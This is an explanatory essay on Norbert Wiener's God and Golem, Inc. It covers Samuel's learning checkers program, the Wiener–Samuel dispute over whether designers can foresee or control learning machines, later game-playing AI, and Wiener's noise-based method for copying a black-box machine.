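# Norbert Wiener's God and Golem, Inc. and the Responsibility of Those Who Make Learning Machines

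## What is God and Golem, Inc., and how did it come to be written?

*God and Golem, Inc.* is a short book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964). The M.I.T. Press published it in 1964 with the subtitle *A Comment on Certain Points where Cybernetics Impinges on Religion*. Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in machines and living beings. The book takes three subjects from that field (machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and people and machines working together) and compares each with older ideas about gods, creatures and sorcerers. The golem of the title is the clay man that a rabbi of Prague brings to life in Jewish legend, and Wiener regarded the machine as its modern counterpart. Much of the book is about morals. Wiener worried less about clever machines than about the people who would use them, especially those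 who would let a machine make a dangerous decision to avoid being held responsible for it.

Wiener was a child prodigy who began college at eleven and earned a Harvard doctorate in philosophy at eighteen. His father, who taught Slavic languages at Harvard, schooled him mostly at home until high school. After his doctorate, Wiener studied under Bertrand Russell and the mathematician G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1919 and taught there until he retired in 1960. Irving Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, ranks Wiener's theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, as his most original work. Wiener treated the whole path of a particle as a single random object, which made it possible to ask how probable a given kind of path is.

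Wiener applied that mathematics during the Second World War, when he worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on anti-aircraft fire. A gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, so he must predict its position from an error-filled record of where it has been. Segal traces cybernetics in part to this work on prediction and in part to Wiener's collaboration with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who studied how living bodies regulate themselves.

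### Cybernetics, feedback and learning machines

Wiener introduced the word "cybernetics" to the public in the title of a technical book, *Cybernetics* (1948), about control and communication "in the animal and the machine". He then explained the ideas to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He took the name from the Greek *kubernetes*, a steersman, which is also the root of the English "governor". He thought communication and control belonged together because a command is a kind of message, and whoever gives one must get a message back to know whether it was understood and obeyed. He also thought one theory could cover both people and machines, because it makes little difference to the person in charge which of them the signal passes through.

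Feedback means correcting an action while it runs, using returning messages to compare its results with what was wanted. A steersman who sees the bow drift left turns the wheel right, looks again, and turns it back. Wiener contrasted the figures that dance on a music box with a kitten batting at a swinging spool. The figures follow a pattern fixed in advance, whatever happens around them, while the kitten adjusts its paw to the spool, helped by signals from its joints and muscles. He wrote that older automata were like the music box, but newer ones had sense organs of a sort, such as photoelectric cells, and could respond to their surroundings.

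In Wiener's account, an organized system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some rule. The system learns if it adjusts that rule in a way that tends to improve its performance by some criterion. This definition does not mention consciousness or understanding. It also separates learning from simple feedback. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature without ever changing its rule, whereas a learning machine changes its rule to do better by a fixed criterion, which somebody has to supply.

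Wiener gave a plainer version in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with *U.S. News & World Report* three weeks before his death. He said that a learning machine plays by a policy, but from time to time examines the results to see whether changing some of the quantities in that policy would improve it. He thought it was a question of terminology whether to call this thinking. His standard example was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM, which for a while beat Samuel.

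### From lectures to book

By the early 1960s Wiener had been writing about the social effects of such machines for well over a decade. In a 1947 open letter he refused to give a researcher at an aircraft company a copy of a wartime paper that might help in building guided missiles. *Cybernetics* already contained long passages on ethics. In the 1950 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* he announced a protest against the inhuman use of human beings, and in the 1954 revision he gave more room to the philosophy of chance and disorder. Steve Heims, a physicist who became Wiener's biographer, compares the two editions in his introduction to a later reprint and misses the bluntness of the original. In 1960 Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*, an article that grew out of a talk to scientists the year before. The historian Sungook Hong notes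 in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) that Wiener described the machines of his own day in this article as more effective than those of the Victorian age, and even dangerous.

In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gives two reasons for writing a new book. Unemployment caused by automation was no longer a conjecture, and cybernetics, which had been a program and "a pious hope" when he first wrote about it, had become a working technique in engineering, biology and medicine. He says he kept the ideas of *The Human Use of Human Beings* and many of its comments, but wanted to discuss the consequences in more detail.

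The material came from a course of lectures Wiener gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris. The Yale course was the Terry Lectures, titled "Prolegomena to Theology", according to the chronology from MIT's guide to his papers, which appears in SNAC's *Wiener, Norbert, 1894-1964*, an entry in an online catalog of archives. Wiener echoes that title in the first chapter, where he calls his inquiry an indispensable prolegomenon, or preliminary, to a proper study of science and religion. He says in the preface that he completely rewrote and reorganized the lectures for print, but he still refers at one point to "this book of lectures", and the abrupt changes of subject suggest breaks between lectures.

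Wiener signed the preface at Sandwich, New Hampshire, on 30 August 1963, more than six months before he died, not weeks before, as some online summaries have it. Early in 1964 he received the National Medal of Science at the White House and then left for Europe. He collapsed in a speech laboratory during a lecture tour of Scandinavia, as Segal relates, and died in Stockholm on 18 March 1964. In *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, a review for Harvard's student newspaper that spring, the future novelist Michael Crichton called the book Wiener's first posthumous publication. It won the National Book Award for Science, Philosophy and Religion in 1965. Jerome Wiesner, a colleague who later became president of MIT, spoke in Wiener's place at the ceremony, according to WNYC's *Roethke and Bellow Headline 1965 National Book Awards* (2017), a note on a recording of the event.

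### Three subjects in eight chapters

The book has fewer than a hundred pages, in eight numbered, untitled chapters. Wiener defends his method in chapter I. In chapter II he names his three subjects and discusses learning machines, mostly through games. Each subject has a religious counterpart, and for learning it is the contest between a creator and his creature, as in the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*.

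Chapters III and IV concern machines that reproduce. The religious counterpart is the creation of man in God's image, so Wiener first works out what an "image" of a machine would be, then argues that one machine could make another in its own image. He saw this subject as a companion to that of chapter II because a species, like an individual, learns in a sense, as natural selection sorts the variations that arise when its members reproduce. Chapter IV contains the technical core, a paraphrase of mathematics from the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), and opens with a mock legal warning to the reader.

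The third subject, people and machines together, takes up most of the second half. It is the one Wiener called ethical, and its counterpart is magic. In chapter V, the longest at more than a fifth of the text, he compares the misuse of automation with sorcery and retells stories of wishes that come true disastrously. He also describes the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines because they are free of human limits and never object. His real-life examples include nuclear war and doctors' power to prolong life. In chapter VI he asks which tasks should go to people and which to machines, using artificial limbs, translation and medical diagnosis as examples.

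Chapter VII is a warning to social scientists. Wiener had long held back from applying cybernetics to society because the figures economists use in their formulas change meaning as society changes. A ton of steel, for example, means something different in the statistics once builders can use aluminum. He thought the ideas of cybernetics should be proven in engineering and biology first. Chapter VIII is a single paragraph that explains the title. Wiener had discussed creative activity under one heading, whether the creator was God, man or machine, so he felt entitled to put them together on the cover.

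### How Wiener compares a god with an inventor

To justify putting them together, Wiener first gives up the religious language of absolutes. If knowledge can only mean omniscience and power can only mean omnipotence, he argues, the discussion will be tangled in metaphysics from the start. He gives the example of a scoffer at a religious meeting who asks whether God can make a stone so heavy that He cannot lift it. If He cannot make the stone, His power is limited. If He can, there is a stone He cannot lift, which also seems to limit His power.

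Wiener thought this was more than a quibble. He placed it among the puzzles that arise when people treat infinity as an ordinary quantity. Infinity divided by infinity, for instance, has no definite value. If *x* and *y* both grow without limit, the ratio *x*/*y* stays at 1 when *y* = *x*, approaches 0 when *y* = *x*², and grows without limit when *y* = √*x*. The result depends on how the two quantities grow, which the word "infinite" leaves out. Wiener concluded that omnipotence and omniscience are loose terms for very great power and knowledge, which express reverence but cannot be defended as metaphysics.

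This is a weak refutation of omnipotence. Thomas Aquinas had held in the thirteenth century that omnipotence extends only to what is possible without contradiction. By that definition, a stone too heavy for an omnipotent being is a contradiction in terms, so failing to make one is no weakness. Wiener's comparison with infinite ratios does not address this point. But he doesn't need a refutation. He only needs to justify discussing limited cases, and his more modest claim that knowledge, power and worship are facts people can study without first accepting a theology is enough for that. Cybernetics could contribute to such a study because knowledge depends on communication and power on control, while the question of what purposes they should serve belongs to both ethics and religion.

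Wiener can compare God with an inventor once he stops treating God's power and knowledge as absolute. In orthodox Jewish and Christian teaching, the Devil is one of God's creatures. His rebellion against an omnipotent and omniscient God would be pointless, and only a fool would attempt it. If God's power is merely very great, the conflict is real and God may lose. Wiener then asks whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game with his own creature. An inventor who builds a machine to play checkers against him is a limited creator, and anyone can answer the question in his case by watching them play.

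Wiener admitted that he was forcing religious situations into a cybernetic frame, and that this did them violence. He defended this by pointing out that anatomists also do violence to what they study, and that there would be no science of anatomy if they didn't. He cautioned that his account of machine reproduction did not model how living things actually reproduce, let alone provide a complete model of divine creation. He insisted only that rejecting an analogy without proof is as risky as asserting one without evidence.

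The first chapter is easy to misquote because Wiener states his opponents' taboos as if they were his own. He writes that discussing God and man in the same breath is blasphemy, that evolution desecrates human values, and that no one may mention living beings and machines together. He then says that those who obey these taboos will gain a reputation for soundness but add very little to knowledge. He thought a scientist should try out forbidden opinions in earnest, at a real risk of heresy, even if he rejects them in the end.

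The limits on God's power also affect what the book implies about machines. According to WNYC, Wiesner had trouble summarizing the argument at the award ceremony and came to the consoling conclusion that man cannot be threatened by the machine because God cannot be threatened by His creation. This is nearly the opposite of chapter II, where the creator may lose to the creature. It also conflicts with Wiener's last interview, in which *U.S. News & World Report* asked him whether computers might someday get the upper hand over men. He answered that there was definitely such a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and that its source was intellectual laziness.

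## How can a learning machine do what its maker did not foresee?

Wiener's main evidence that a creator can lose to his own creature was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Samuel wrote the first version in 1952 and added learning in 1955. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who had programmed it. The program started with the rules, a push toward finishing off a won game, and a list of features of a position that might be relevant to winning. Samuel did not specify how much each feature counted, or even whether it was good or bad.

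Samuel chose checkers because its simple rules left him free to concentrate on learning. The game is still too big to calculate to the end. He estimated that exploring it fully would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries for a machine making three choices every billionth of a second.

### Look-ahead and the figure of merit

The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It usually searched at least three moves deep in the opening, counting each side's turn as one move. If a capture was pending, it searched deeper, up to a limit of twenty. It took about 30 seconds over each move. It then scored every position at the end of the search.

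Samuel's program had to account for the opponent's replies, because it could reach the position with the highest score only if the opponent cooperated. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +8 and −5, and another allows replies that lead to +3 and +1. A sensible opponent will answer the first move with the reply that leads to −5, so the program plays the second, which guarantees at least +1. The program worked backward through the whole tree of moves in this way, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

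The scores came from a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move. Wiener calls this sum a figure of merit and, for simplicity, attaches it directly to the next move. His three features are command of squares, mobility and number of pieces. He says their relative importance might be 10:3:2 or 9:4:4, but doesn't work out what difference that would make. The choice of weights can decide the move. Suppose move A scores 3 for command and nothing for mobility or pieces, while move B scores 2, 2 and 1. The first set of weights favors A by 30 to 28, and the second favors B by 30 to 27.

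| Weights (command : mobility : pieces) | Move A (3, 0, 0) | Move B (2, 2, 1) | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:3:2 | 30 | 28 | A |
| 9:4:4 | 27 | 30 | B |

The board is the same in both rows. A scores higher only if the weight on command is greater than twice the weight on mobility plus the weight on pieces. The first set of weights meets this condition, since 10 is greater than 8, but the second does not, since 9 is less than 12.

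Wiener says that a machine that always uses the same weights will seem to have a rigid personality, much as someone playing chess by mail comes to know an opponent from his moves alone. Anyone who finds its weak point can exploit it the same way every time. A learning machine keeps a record of past games and uses it to judge the weights. Suppose the record contains a position from a game it won, with features (2, 3, 1), and one from a game it lost, with features (3, 1, 0). The weights 10:3:2 give the won position 31 and the lost one 33, so the lost position scores higher. The weights 9:4:4 give them 34 and 31, so the machine switches to those weights. The next time it has to choose between A and B, it plays B.

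A real machine would need far more than two positions, but this toy case shows how a machine can surprise its designer. Nobody programmed it to prefer B. The preference came from two old games in which neither A nor B need have appeared, so the designer would have to know the record as well as the program to predict it. Wiener describes such a machine as continually turning itself into a different machine. Its opponents partly determine how it plays, since their moves shape the record.

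### How Samuel's program learned

Wiener's machine stops between games to compare its weights with the results, but Samuel's program changed its weights during the game, after its own moves. Samuel reasoned that a score based on looking ahead is more reliable than one based on the current board alone, even if both use the same weights. The program therefore saved its score for each position it reached and, a move later, compared that with the score from a fresh search. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favor. If the new score was lower, it gave them less.

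For every feature, the program kept a running measure of how often the feature had pointed in the same direction as the surprise. It set the weights from those measures instead of acting on each surprise separately. A feature whose measure was three times another's got eight times the weight. The program used 16 features at a time and held 22 in reserve. A feature that repeatedly ranked last went to the back of the reserve list, and the one at the front replaced it.

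The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, it was presumed to be on the wrong track, and the program cut its heaviest weight to zero. Samuel compared this to searching for the highest peak in a landscape with many lower ones, where a climber who only goes up can get stuck on a lower one.

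The first 28 games were erratic. At least 20 different features held the heaviest weight at some point, and two returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed, so what had counted as good now counted as bad. Some fairly good amateurs called the program tricky but beatable. Bad play also fooled it easily, because an opponent's blunder made the program's earlier position look better than it was. To counter this, Samuel had it change its weights less after good surprises than after bad ones.

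The program could also learn by rote, storing positions along with their scores. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score had come from another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. By 1959 it had about 53,000 positions on tape, and it discarded those it had not used for a while. Rote learning produced good openings and a knowledge of many endings, but did little for the middle game. Adjusting the weights had nearly the opposite effect. After 28 games, that version played a good middle game but still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

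Accounts differ on how long the program took to overtake Samuel. Samuel said 8 or 10 hours, while Wiener said 10 to 20 hours in 1960 and "a day or so" in *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener adds that Samuel beat the program again after some further instruction and practice. If so, the recovery did not last. Gilbert Burck (1964) reported that autumn, in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, that the program consistently beat Samuel.

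Samuel was no expert, though, and the program did much worse against experts. It won a well-publicized game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, but Samuel admits in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that it still could not outplay the masters. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of their games by mail and drew a hurried game over the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, later beat newer versions twice.

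Wiener had sometimes claimed more than this. In an essay quoted in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a late-1960s polemic by the computer scientist Seymour Papert, Wiener says that checkers programs already play better than a master up to the end game. Samuel's results do not support that. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener says more carefully that the program may begin to approach master level with more work on its endings. His argument depends only on the program having beaten its maker.

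### Perfect play and the need for a test

Wiener distinguished this kind of play from the game theory of the mathematician John von Neumann. In that theory, a player makes the best possible move on the assumption that the opponent will do the same until the end of the game. People can play ticktacktoe this way, which makes it dull. Wiener says an omniscient being would find chess just as dull, but it is still a contest for everyone else.

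In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) also doubted that perfect play is the best policy against an imperfect opponent. His example is Nelson, who knew that the continental navies had little experience at sea and took risks that would have been foolish against an ideal enemy. A player who studies an opponent's record can exploit such weaknesses, and a machine that learns from past games does something similar.

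The contrast is not quite as sharp as Wiener makes it. Samuel's program, like von Neumann's player, assumed that its opponent would always choose the best reply. But it looked only a few moves ahead and used a learned guess in place of the rest of the calculation, which it could not carry out. Samuel remarks that a perfect scoring system would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game every time.

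Learning of this kind requires some way to tell success from failure. A checkers player may be very unsure how to win, but he always knows whether he has won. Wiener's counterexample is the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*. The balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves, the mallets are flamingos, the arches are soldiers who wander off, and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules and sending players to be beheaded. Nobody could learn a successful policy for this game because winning has no meaning in it. Wiener thought that many other activities did have a usable test, or that people would give them one. He had no reason to doubt that planners were already turning war and business into formal games.

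Samuel asked for much the same things: a definite goal, at least one intermediate measure known to point toward it, and definite rules. He noted that many economically important problems have no such rules. In his program the intermediate measure was the advantage in pieces, and he fixed its sign himself so that the program could not change it. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have learned to get better at losing its pieces. The program learned by making its scores at one move agree with its scores a little later. Samuel saw that without the intermediate measure, it could do this perfectly by counting the squares on the board, whose number never changes.

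So playing could not change the part of the program that defined its task, which limits what Wiener can conclude from it. Samuel did not foresee the weights, but he chose their purpose. A designer who chooses that purpose badly has a different problem, which Wiener explained with old stories about wishes.

### The game between creator and creature

Wiener used checkers to examine the contest between God and the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. Limiting God's power makes the contest real, but it doesn't explain how God could play a significant game against an opponent He freely chose to create, whose every possible action seems to come from Him.

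Samuel's program is a small example. It beat Samuel, although everything it could do depended on what he had written. The maker of an opponent decides what it is able to do, but that does not tell him what it will do in a particular position after a particular history. This uncertainty is enough for a real game, even though there is nothing mysterious about where the machine's abilities came from.

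The comparison fits Job better than Milton. In Job there is a clear test, whether Job will curse God, and God limits how far Satan may go. Milton's Satan rebels against the rules themselves, whereas the checkers program always played by Samuel's rules and his definition of winning, and Samuel could turn it off. Wiener's example shows that a maker can lose a game he has set up, but it would take a further argument to show that a creature can escape its maker's control.

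Wiener anticipates the objection that the designer must have built in all this unexpected intelligence. He agrees that this is true in one sense, but denies that the designer must have foreseen all the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argues, he could easily have beaten the program. This does not follow, because someone who knows every move a perfect ticktacktoe machine will make still cannot beat it, and a machine that cannot learn might win by calculating faster. Samuel's own paper is better evidence, because it shows that he did not know the right weights when he started and watched the program try one set after another.

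### Wiener against Samuel

Wiener and Samuel had already argued about this in *Science* before the book came out. In his 1960 article, Wiener attacked the common opinion that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He thought people drew from this the comforting conclusion that a machine must always remain under its maker's control. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. His chief example was the checkers program, which he credited with originality in its tactics and even in the detailed weighting of its strategy.

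Wiener's second argument does not depend on the machine's originality. Even if people can eventually understand anything a machine does, they may understand it too late, because the machine works much faster than they do. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. An operator with his hand on the switch is in a similar position if he can't tell when to use it. This seems to me the stronger argument, since it would apply even to a fast machine that never learned anything.

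Samuel replied that September that "a machine is not a genie", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, barring a malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. (The version in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, a newsletter article hostile to such warnings, includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".) Any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer specified. Samuel said that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

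Some of his colleagues would have readily accepted the last option. According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. But Wiener did not need to go that far. He and Samuel can both be right, because Wiener's claim was about what designers can foresee, and Samuel's reply was mostly about where a machine's behavior comes from. Samuel wrote the procedure that changed the weights, so the weights came from rules he had specified, but he could not have written the weights down in advance.

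Wiener was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In a 1949 article for the *New York Times*, unpublished in his lifetime, he warned that every degree of independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", as Vice quotes him. That sounds like a machine with a will. Three years later he wrote nearly the opposite, that a machine's dangers do not come from any independent will or purpose and merely embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

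Burck gives Samuel's position more fully. Samuel expected programs that would change their own rules, and others that would change how they changed them. He even expected machines to design more powerful machines. But he thought someone would first have to show a machine how to do each of these things, and that this would take more understanding than the machine had. The program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

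This is hard to reconcile with Samuel's own experience. He could not define some of the concepts that checkers experts used, and he did not know which weights were best. He understood a method of improvement, and with it he made a program that played better than he did without first understanding checkers at that level himself. His position was stronger on the features, because the program could choose among those he supplied and combine some of them but could not invent a new one. In 1967 Samuel listed this first among the program's defects and reported no progress with it.

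He allowed one exception, which was that people might someday build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy at about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night.

Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview for social scientists, Samuel (1962) calls the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on Wiener's 1952 paper of that name, Samuel (1981) describes the later Wiener as having "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and regrets that Wiener did not live to see how largely unjustified his fears were. He also faults the earlier Wiener for complacency, because Wiener had thought that computers would always be severely limited. Computers had done a great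 deal of good by 1981, but most of them did bookkeeping and information processing by fixed rules, so their record was little evidence about machines that learn.

Still, neither man thought that anyone could blame the machine. Samuel's view makes the designer responsible, because if a machine's intentions are the programmer's, or follow from rules he wrote, the programmer is acting through it. Wiener's view also makes the operators and owners responsible, since they decide to rely on a machine they cannot fully predict. They have to watch it and be able to stop it in time. In his last interview, he told U.S. News & World Report that people who worship the machine and leave everything to it have themselves to thank for the trouble that follows. If the machine ends up smarter than they are, he said, that will be suicide and not assassination. Samuel's argument has a gap, since tracing an action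 to a designer's rules does not show that the designer could have expected it. Later philosophers took up the question of whether that excuses him.

### The forecast about chess

The forecast that machines would master chess within 10 to 25 years is sometimes credited to Wiener, but it came from his friends. In 1960 he attributed it to friends working on the problem and declined to make a forecast himself because he was no chess expert. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he describes the friends as reasonably proficient chess players and reports their view that chess will then cease to interest human players. The book repeats the range of 10 to 25 years, although more than three years had passed. Asked in the interview why chess machines could not yet beat their inventors, Wiener did make a prediction of his own, without a date: "It will be so with chess, but it's a much bigger job."

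The game-playing machines of the time showed little evidence that they could do what their makers did not foresee. Wiener said in 1960 that they played a respectable amateur game, but in the book he calls them comparatively poor players that seldom reach that level. Burck wrote in 1964 that none could play much better than an advanced novice.

The first half of the forecast came true in 1983, when Belle, a chess machine built at Bell Laboratories, became the first computer to earn the title of master in the United States. That was 23 years after the article and about 20 after Wiener finished the book. Simon's forecast was much less accurate. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1964 he still stood by that prediction. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

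The second half was wrong. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, 25 years after Kasparov's defeat, and players at every level now train with programs that none of them could beat. Wiener's friends seem to have confused a game that machines play better than people with a game that people know how to play perfectly, though Wiener himself distinguished the two. Ticktacktoe is dull because people know how to play it perfectly. A machine that plays chess better than any person does not give anyone that knowledge, so a game between two people is as uncertain as before. Even a complete solution may not matter much if nobody can memorize it. A team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and people still compete for the world title.

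### Learned play since Samuel

Wiener predicted that Go would still challenge engineers after machines had mastered chess, and it did for almost twenty years. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, it played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have chosen that move about one time in ten thousand. AlphaGo had first trained on human games, but in 2017 its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules and games against itself.

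AlphaZero started without a list of features. It used an artificial neural network to learn them along with the weights, which Samuel had been unable to make his program do. Samuel had mentioned networks of this general kind in 1959 and thought them a long way from practical. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, still uses the other half of his design, looking ahead through a tree of moves and scoring the positions it reaches. Its developers replaced their handwritten scoring rules with a learned network, deleting the last of the old rules in 2023.

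Samuel could still say, correctly, that people put in the rules of the game, the test of success and the method of learning, and this matters for responsibility. But it no longer supports his view that a designer must understand a skill better than the machine he teaches. Machines have also produced original results outside games. Simon also predicted that a computer would discover an important new mathematical theorem by 1967. It took far longer, but by 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

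A program that plays well can still have the weakness that Wiener saw in a fixed set of weights. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program well above the level of any human professional. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a trick that another program had found by playing against it repeatedly. A human player would probably have noticed the trick after a game or two. The program had learned from millions of games in training, but it was not learning from its games against Pelrine, and the trick kept working.

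## Can a machine make another machine in its own image?

A checkers program can improve from one game to the next. Wiener thought that machines could also change from one generation to the next, as species do, if they could produce copies that varied a little. He explained natural selection by three facts: offspring resemble their parents, they also differ in ways they can pass on, and a few of these differences help the line survive while most make survival less likely. So he first had to show that a machine can have offspring. He offered what mathematicians call an existence proof by describing one method that would work, even if there were others.

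### Pictorial and operative images

Wiener distinguished pictorial images, which look like their originals, from operative images, which perform the functions of their originals whether or not they look like them. In the legend of Pygmalion, a sculptor carves a statue, Galatea, that looks like his ideal woman. Wiener calls this a pictorial image. When the gods bring the statue to life, it also becomes an operative image, because it can do what a woman does.

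The two kinds can coincide. A lathe can follow the outline of a wooden gunstock and cut another usable one, but only because a gunstock's purpose is so simple that the right shape is enough. A printed circuit does something more complicated, but a press can make one by printing a picture of the circuit in metallic ink. The picture conducts electricity and works as the circuit.

Wiener cared about operative images because they can replace their originals in use. He defined both machines and organized systems as things that turn incoming messages into outgoing ones. A message is a series of quantities over time, such as voltages, and the output at any moment can depend on all the input so far. The definition does not depend on what the machine is made of or where it gets its energy, so an amplifier built from vacuum tubes and one built from transistors could be operative images of each other.

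### Testing a machine with noise

To copy a machine he could not open, Wiener needed to find out what it would do with any possible input. Engineers already knew how to do this for linear circuits, in which the response to two inputs added together is the sum of the responses to each. They feed in a sine wave, measure how much the circuit strengthens and delays it, and repeat at other frequencies. They can then predict the response to other signals by treating them as sums of sine waves.

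This fails if the circuit is nonlinear. A circuit that squares its input turns 1 into 1 and 2 into 4, but turns their sum, 3, into 9 instead of 5. A sine wave comes out at twice its original frequency, with a constant added. When Wiener came to MIT, engineers were extending the linear methods to cover such circuits. He compared their accumulating corrections to the epicycles piled up in the last stages of Ptolemy's astronomy.

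Wiener's solution was to feed random noise into the machine. An electric current is a stream of separate electrons, so it fluctuates slightly and irregularly. Engineers call this the shot effect, and instrument makers sold generators that produced it. If the noise runs long enough, it will eventually come close to any given signal. Wiener concluded that anyone who knows how a machine responds to noise also knows how it will respond to any other input.

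The machine's response to noise is therefore a message that describes the machine, and someone could use that message to build another one. Wiener compared this to the joke that a hen is merely an egg's way of making another egg. He thought a telegraph line could conceivably transmit a human being, although he did not know how to do it and suspected that nobody ever would.

### The copying procedure

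Nobody could record the response to every possible run of noise. Wiener instead treated the unknown machine, which he called a black box, as a sum of simpler machines whose workings he knew, which he called white boxes. Engineers can add machines by giving them the same input and adding their output voltages. They can also multiply a machine by a constant, by scaling its output. To copy the black box, they need to know how much of each white box to put into the sum. They can find out as follows:

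1. Connect one noise generator to both the black box and a white box.
2. Multiply the two outputs together at every moment.
3. Average the product over a long time.
4. Scale the white box's output by that average.
5. Do the same for the other white boxes, and add up their scaled outputs.

The average measures how much the two boxes have in common. If their outputs tend to have the same sign, the average is large. If the outputs are unrelated, the positive and negative products cancel out.

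Wiener required the white boxes to be *closed*, *normal* and *orthogonal*. They are closed if some combination of them can come as close as desired to any machine. They are normal if the square of each box's output averages 1 when the box is fed standard noise. They are orthogonal if the product of the outputs of any two boxes averages zero. Without orthogonality, the measurement for one white box would include part of another's contribution.

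In theory, the average in step 3 should cover all possible runs of noise. Wiener could replace it with an average over time because shot noise is ergodic, which means that a single long enough run shows every kind of fluctuation in the right proportions. Similarly, rolling one fair die 6,000 times gives about the same average as rolling 6,000 fair dice once. This would not work with a bag of dice loaded in different ways, since rolling one of them forever would reveal nothing about the rest. For shot noise, the two averages agree with probability 1, which Wiener noted is certainty in practice though not in theory.

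### A box that squares its input

The simplest example is a black box without memory that squares its input. Let the input *u* be Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The averages of *u*², *u*³ and *u*⁴ are then 1, 0 and 3. Three white boxes are enough to reproduce it. The first always gives 1, the second gives *u*, and the third gives (*u*² − 1)/√2.

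| White box | Product with *u*² | Average of the product | Scaled output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *u*² | 1 | 1 |
| *u* | *u*³ | 0 | 0 |
| (*u*² − 1)/√2 | (*u*⁴ − *u*²)/√2 | (3 − 1)/√2 = √2 | *u*² − 1 |

The scaled outputs add up to 1 + 0 + *u*² − 1, which is *u*². The copy matches the original for every input, although nobody has looked inside the black box.

Using *u*² as the third white box would give the wrong answer. The averages for 1, *u* and *u*² are 1, 0 and 3, which would make the copy 1 + 3*u*². This error occurs because *u*² has an average of 1, so it overlaps with the first white box. Subtracting 1 removes the overlap, and dividing by √2 brings the output to standard strength.

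Most machines also respond to earlier inputs. Wiener's white boxes therefore summarize the input's past as a list of numbers called Laguerre coefficients, each calculated by weighting the past differently. They then combine these numbers using Hermite polynomials, such as the three in the table. The number of white boxes grows quickly with the degree of the polynomials. Ten coefficients give 286 possible terms up to the third degree and 3,003 up to the fifth. Wiener admitted that the multipliers were expensive, but argued that whether the machine was possible mattered more than its cost.

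So far, a person has to read the averages and set the white boxes. Wiener pointed out that the apparatus could do this itself, using feedback to adjust each white box to its proper level. The white boxes, which could have become almost any machine, then become a copy of the original machine. He regarded this as a kind of learning, and said the same of similar methods developed by the engineers Amar Bose and Dennis Gabor.

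### How faithful is the copy?

Wiener's claim that white boxes can approximate "any machine whatever" needs qualifying. He excluded machines that start oscillating on their own. According to *Gradient Boosted Filters For Signal Processing* (2024), the closely related Volterra series can approximate a nonlinear system arbitrarily closely, but with restrictions where the output jumps suddenly, and most users keep only a few terms.

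The noise must also be the right kind. Zabolotnii (2026), in *A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input*, calculates how much accuracy is lost when white boxes designed for Gaussian noise are used with another kind. For terms up to the square, symmetric noise causes no loss. With one strongly lopsided kind of noise, the expected squared error is 32 times that of a method matched to the noise.

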